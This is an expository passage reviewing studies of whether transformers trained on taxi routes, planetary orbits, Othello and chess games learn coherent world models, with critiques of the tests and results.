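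But the variable behind the counts often partly reflects how people write. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. Number representations have a period of 10 because people count in tens. A representation built from counts will therefore be accurate only where writing matches the world.

Such distortions can also help show what the language model contributes. Barenholtz proposes testing probes on items whose described place or date conflicts with what their names suggest. A story could put a town with a French name in the mountains of Peru. A probe on static vectors for the name alone would still place the town in France, while a probe on a language model should place it in Peru only if the model has computed the location from the story.

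## Street maps and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the expected variable

Good predictions are weak evidence that a network has computed the variable behind them. In one version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but all its moves are legal until a column fills up. On a board with 1,000 rows, its moves are all legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they propose two stricter tests and apply them to networks that predict taxi routes.

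### Same junction, same future

The tests apply to any deterministic finite automaton, meaning a world with a finite number of states in which each action leads to one definite next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states that differ in what can happen next, some sequence of actions is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next action can miss the difference.

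A map with four junctions shows how this works. A and B are in the north, with D south of A and C south of B. Two-way streets join A to B, A to D and B to C, but no street joins C to D. A car starts at A.

| Route from A | Ends at | Legal next turn | Legal pairs of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| south | D | north | north–east, north–south |
| east, west, south | D | north | north–east, north–south |
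| east, south | C | north | north–west, north–south |

The first two routes both end at D, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The same-state test, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, checks this. If the network accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other, the pair scores 0; otherwise, it scores 1.

The different-state test, or sequence distinction, compares routes that end at different junctions, such as "south", which ends at D, and "east, south", which ends at C. North is the only legal turn from either junction, so the difference appears one turn later, and the shortest continuation that is legal from D but not from C is "north, east". The researchers list all such continuations for each pair of states. Recall is the share of the list that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after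 the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

A network that confuses C with D might accept "north, east" after both routes, which gives a recall of 0. It could still pass the usual test, which checks only whether the top-ranked next turn is legal. South is legal after going north from either dead end, so the network could pass by ranking south first.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network recovers the automaton completely if, after every possible history, it accepts all the legal next actions and no others. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore go slightly too far when they conclude from the taxi and orbit results that perfect next-token prediction does not imply a perfect internal model. Nearly perfect prediction guarantees very little, but perfect prediction would at least guarantee perfect behaviour, although a lookup table could produce the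 same behaviour.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, each street labelled with a compass direction. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the directions from one to the other. They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

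All three models produced legal routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. The table compares the usual measures with the new tests. The linear probe predicts the current junction from the last layer.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe | Same state | Different state, precision | Different state, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
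| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly. But when two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination, it accepted different continuations half the time.

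That score of 0.50 probably makes the network look less consistent than it is. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement failed the pair. If each continuation had 40 turns and disagreements were independent, disagreeing about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the pairs. A network gives every turn some probability, so the score also depends on the threshold for counting a turn as accepted, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%. At 0.01%, the same network scored 0.79 on the same-state test and still had a recall of 0.97. At 0.0001%, the same-state score reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave a perfect result, but 0.01% came fairly close.

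A network can pass these tests at the 1% threshold. Vafa and colleagues ran them on the original Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for same states, and had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00 for different states. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for same states, and had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27 for different states. The researchers also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, the strongest of them at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

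The training data explain part of the failure of the two networks trained on shortest routes. The test builds its histories from random walks, which are rarely shortest routes, so the training data contained few sequences like them. The test also requires a network to accept every legal turn, but a network that predicts shortest routes well gives almost no probability to legal turns that lengthen the route. A network only needs to retain what helps it predict its own training data, and predicting shortest routes requires less than the whole street map.

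The gap has practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of legal routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes had about 38 turns on average, so roughly a third of routes would have included a detour, and a single detour was apparently enough to make most of those routes illegal. With detours at 10% of turns, only 6% of routes were legal. The random-walk network still produced legal routes 93% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, and 51% when three quarters were.

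The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes. They kept the real junctions and added the real streets that a route used. Whenever a route took an impossible turn, they added a false street to whichever nearby junction let the route continue legally for longest. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The researchers also took correct routes and changed one direction in 20% of them, which matched the network's share of illegal routes. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes are not just occasional errors in using a correct map.

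The reconstructed map is less conclusive than it looks, because routes with errors can fit more than one map. The reconstruction procedure failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. The probe still identified the current junction 99% of the time, so the network may well compute the car's location and then apply unreliable rules about which streets leave it. Editing its internal representation of the location would test this, but Vafa and colleagues studied only the network's outputs and what a probe could read.

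### What a network assumes when it learns something new

A network's predictions on its original task might depend on shortcuts that work only there, so *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps between examples in one way rather than another. If a network has learned that the state of the world is what matters, it should treat new quantities as depending on the state too.

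On the four-junction map, the test would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network to predict the label from a handful of routes. Suppose the network learns from "south" that D has the label 1. It should then answer 1 for "east, west, south" without having seen that route. The researchers repeat this with many random labellings and compare the answers for pairs of inputs. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's answer. The two scores are

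respecting state: P( m(x) = m(x′) ), when φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state: 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

averaged over labellings and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer would score well on the first and badly on the second.

One advantage of this test over ordinary probing is that its result doesn't depend on how a researcher describes the state. Labelling Othello discs "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" makes no difference, because the test only checks whether two states are the same.

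Networks had difficulty even in a simple world, where an agent moves left or right, or stays put, on a line with two to five positions. Every kind of network tested predicted legal moves perfectly with five positions, but the scores for respecting and distinguishing state fell as the number of positions grew. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on these two measures, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

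### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force.

A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position of each planet from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

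In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers created 100 small tasks in which the answer was a linear function of that state and fine-tuned the network on each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the force vectors poorly. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, to find what law the predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies.

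| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on this method's predictions recovered Newton's law in every sample.

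Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that no short formula describes its predictions. The five samples were chosen at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A search that returns five unrelated formulas for one function is probably fitting noise.

The comparison with the true state is also unfair in one respect. The force depends on the planet's own mass, which the comparison method received directly, while the network had to infer it from two labelled points on each test orbit. No network could have computed the mass from the positions, because it has practically no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star.

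But this cannot explain all of the failure. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This removes the planet's mass from the problem, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. It showed the same weak bias towards Newton's state, and the fitted law was m₁/exp(r).

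A model can predict orbits accurately without computing forces. A planet's elliptical path, the time it takes to complete an orbit and its current place on the ellipse are enough to predict every later position. This description contains the same information about the motion as position, velocity and the star's mass, but the force may be hard to learn from it with only a few examples. In the first section's terms, the force may be present but not usable by this particular learner.

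*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that the number of past positions a transformer can use, its context length, controls which model it learns. With a long context, the transformer learns a Keplerian model based on the geometry of the whole orbit. With a short context, it learns a Newtonian model based on local forces, presumably because it can estimate velocity and acceleration well from a few recent positions but can't reliably fit an ellipse to them.

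The reply also finds that transformers need some general biases to learn the right model, including spatial smoothness. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones, as with the numbers in modular addition. A law that depends smoothly on distance is hard to learn from a few examples if the network has no reliable measure of distance. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained did fail to find Newton's law, but this doesn't show that a transformer can't learn to compute forces by predicting orbits.

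They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether the models would guess the relevant law, not whether they could apply it.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. For the inductive-bias test, they fine-tuned it on random labels for boards, and it scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. A transformer that learned the same small tasks from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Surprisingly, training on Othello had not helped on either measure.

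The researchers suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal next moves. To check, they measured how well it told different boards apart. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. The four other kinds of network they trained showed the same pattern. They also fine-tuned Mamba, a network of another design, to output the board itself. It often got discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

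A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers didn't match the pairs of boards for how many discs they have in common. Boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than other pairs do. Even a network with a perfect internal board would tend to give nearly identical boards the same answer after seeing only 100 examples with random labels.

Othello networks still appear to represent the board. Editing that representation in similar networks changes the predicted moves as the rules require, even when the edited board cannot occur in play. This is compatible with the fine-tuning results because a fine-tuned network gives its answer from its last layer, which has to keep only what matters for the next move. The activations also keep some information about the order of moves, and a network fine-tuned on a few examples can rely on that instead. A network can therefore use a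 variable for its original task without relying on it when learning a new one.

The researchers' own transfer experiments are also evidence that the network represents the board. They fine-tuned networks to answer whether Black or White had more discs, which depends on the colour of every disc. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, with 96.5% against 85.5%.

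The number of fine-tuning examples affected the scores considerably, while the number of training steps hardly mattered. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A researcher who used only 10 examples could have reported that the network merges different boards, and one who used only 500 could have reported that it splits identical ones. However, the network didn't do well on both measures with any number of examples, so the small size of the main training set can't be the only reason for its low scores.

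### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used neither fine-tuning nor probability thresholds. They tested whether a chess-playing network is sound, meaning that its chosen reply to every legal sequence of moves is also legal. One illegal reply is enough to show that a network is not sound.

To find counterexamples, they had an adversary play White against the network. The adversary may make only legal moves, so every sequence it produces could occur in a real game. Its strongest strategy looks one move ahead. For each legal move, the adversary checks the probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The adversary wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

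The researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, using different sets of random, human and computer games and different training objectives. Those trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. Each adversary then played 1,000 games against each network, starting from 10-move openings taken from the training data. The table shows how often each adversary beat two of the networks trained only to predict the next token. The researchers also tested the network trained on human games with openings of 60 random moves, which are unlike anything in its training data.

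| How White chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite legal move | 17.2% | 35.1% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% | 49.5% |
| The legal move the network found least likely | 51.6% | 37.4% |
| The legal move that most misled a board probe | 54.1% | 24.5% |
| Looking ahead for illegal replies | 97.2% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Networks trained on more games were harder to beat. The one trained on human games looked the most reliable at first, and from ordinary openings the strongest strategy beat it less than 40% of the time. The random openings more than doubled that rate, which means that much of its apparent reliability depended on the games staying close to those it was trained on. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had the same weakness.

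Soundness is a strict standard, because an adversary that examines every legal move on every turn can find errors that hardly ever occur in normal play. A player with a nearly perfect picture of the board could still fail. About half of the strongest adversary's wins against the network trained on 10 million random games came from the network wrongly declaring the game over, not from a mistake about the board. But errors were also common without an adversary. When the two networks in the table played both sides from ordinary openings, they broke a rule in 26% and 43% of games.

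Some networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract picture of the board. The cause could also be the networks' GPT-2 design, which has a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence. Training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the end of the longest game.

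### Whether the decoded board drives the moves

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they could decode play no causal role in most of their networks' predictions. Part of their evidence comes from the adversary that tried to mislead the board probe. It made the probe less accurate, but was usually no better at causing illegal moves than an adversary that moved at random. When it did cause one, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so the network was contradicting a board that could be read from its own activations. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of these illegal moves were legal on the decoded board.

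They also trained networks to predict moves and report the board at the same time. With the largest sets of games, the probes then identified almost every piece correctly, but the networks were about as easy to beat as before. They calculated that the change in activation needed to improve the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the change needed to improve the predicted move.

All of these probes read the last layer. Edits to the board at that layer had no effect on Othello networks either, probably because no layers remain to compute which moves are legal. The right angles are also weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

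The results show that the networks don't select moves using a board representation in the last layer, and that training a network to report the board there doesn't make it follow the rules. They are much weaker evidence about the earlier layers. In Karvonen's chess networks, which learned from the same kind of human games, editing the board representation changed the moves. Researchers could test whether this also happens in Balogh and Jelasity's networks by taking a position where the adversary has just forced an illegal move, correcting the board representation in the middle layers, and checking whether the network then chooses a legal move.
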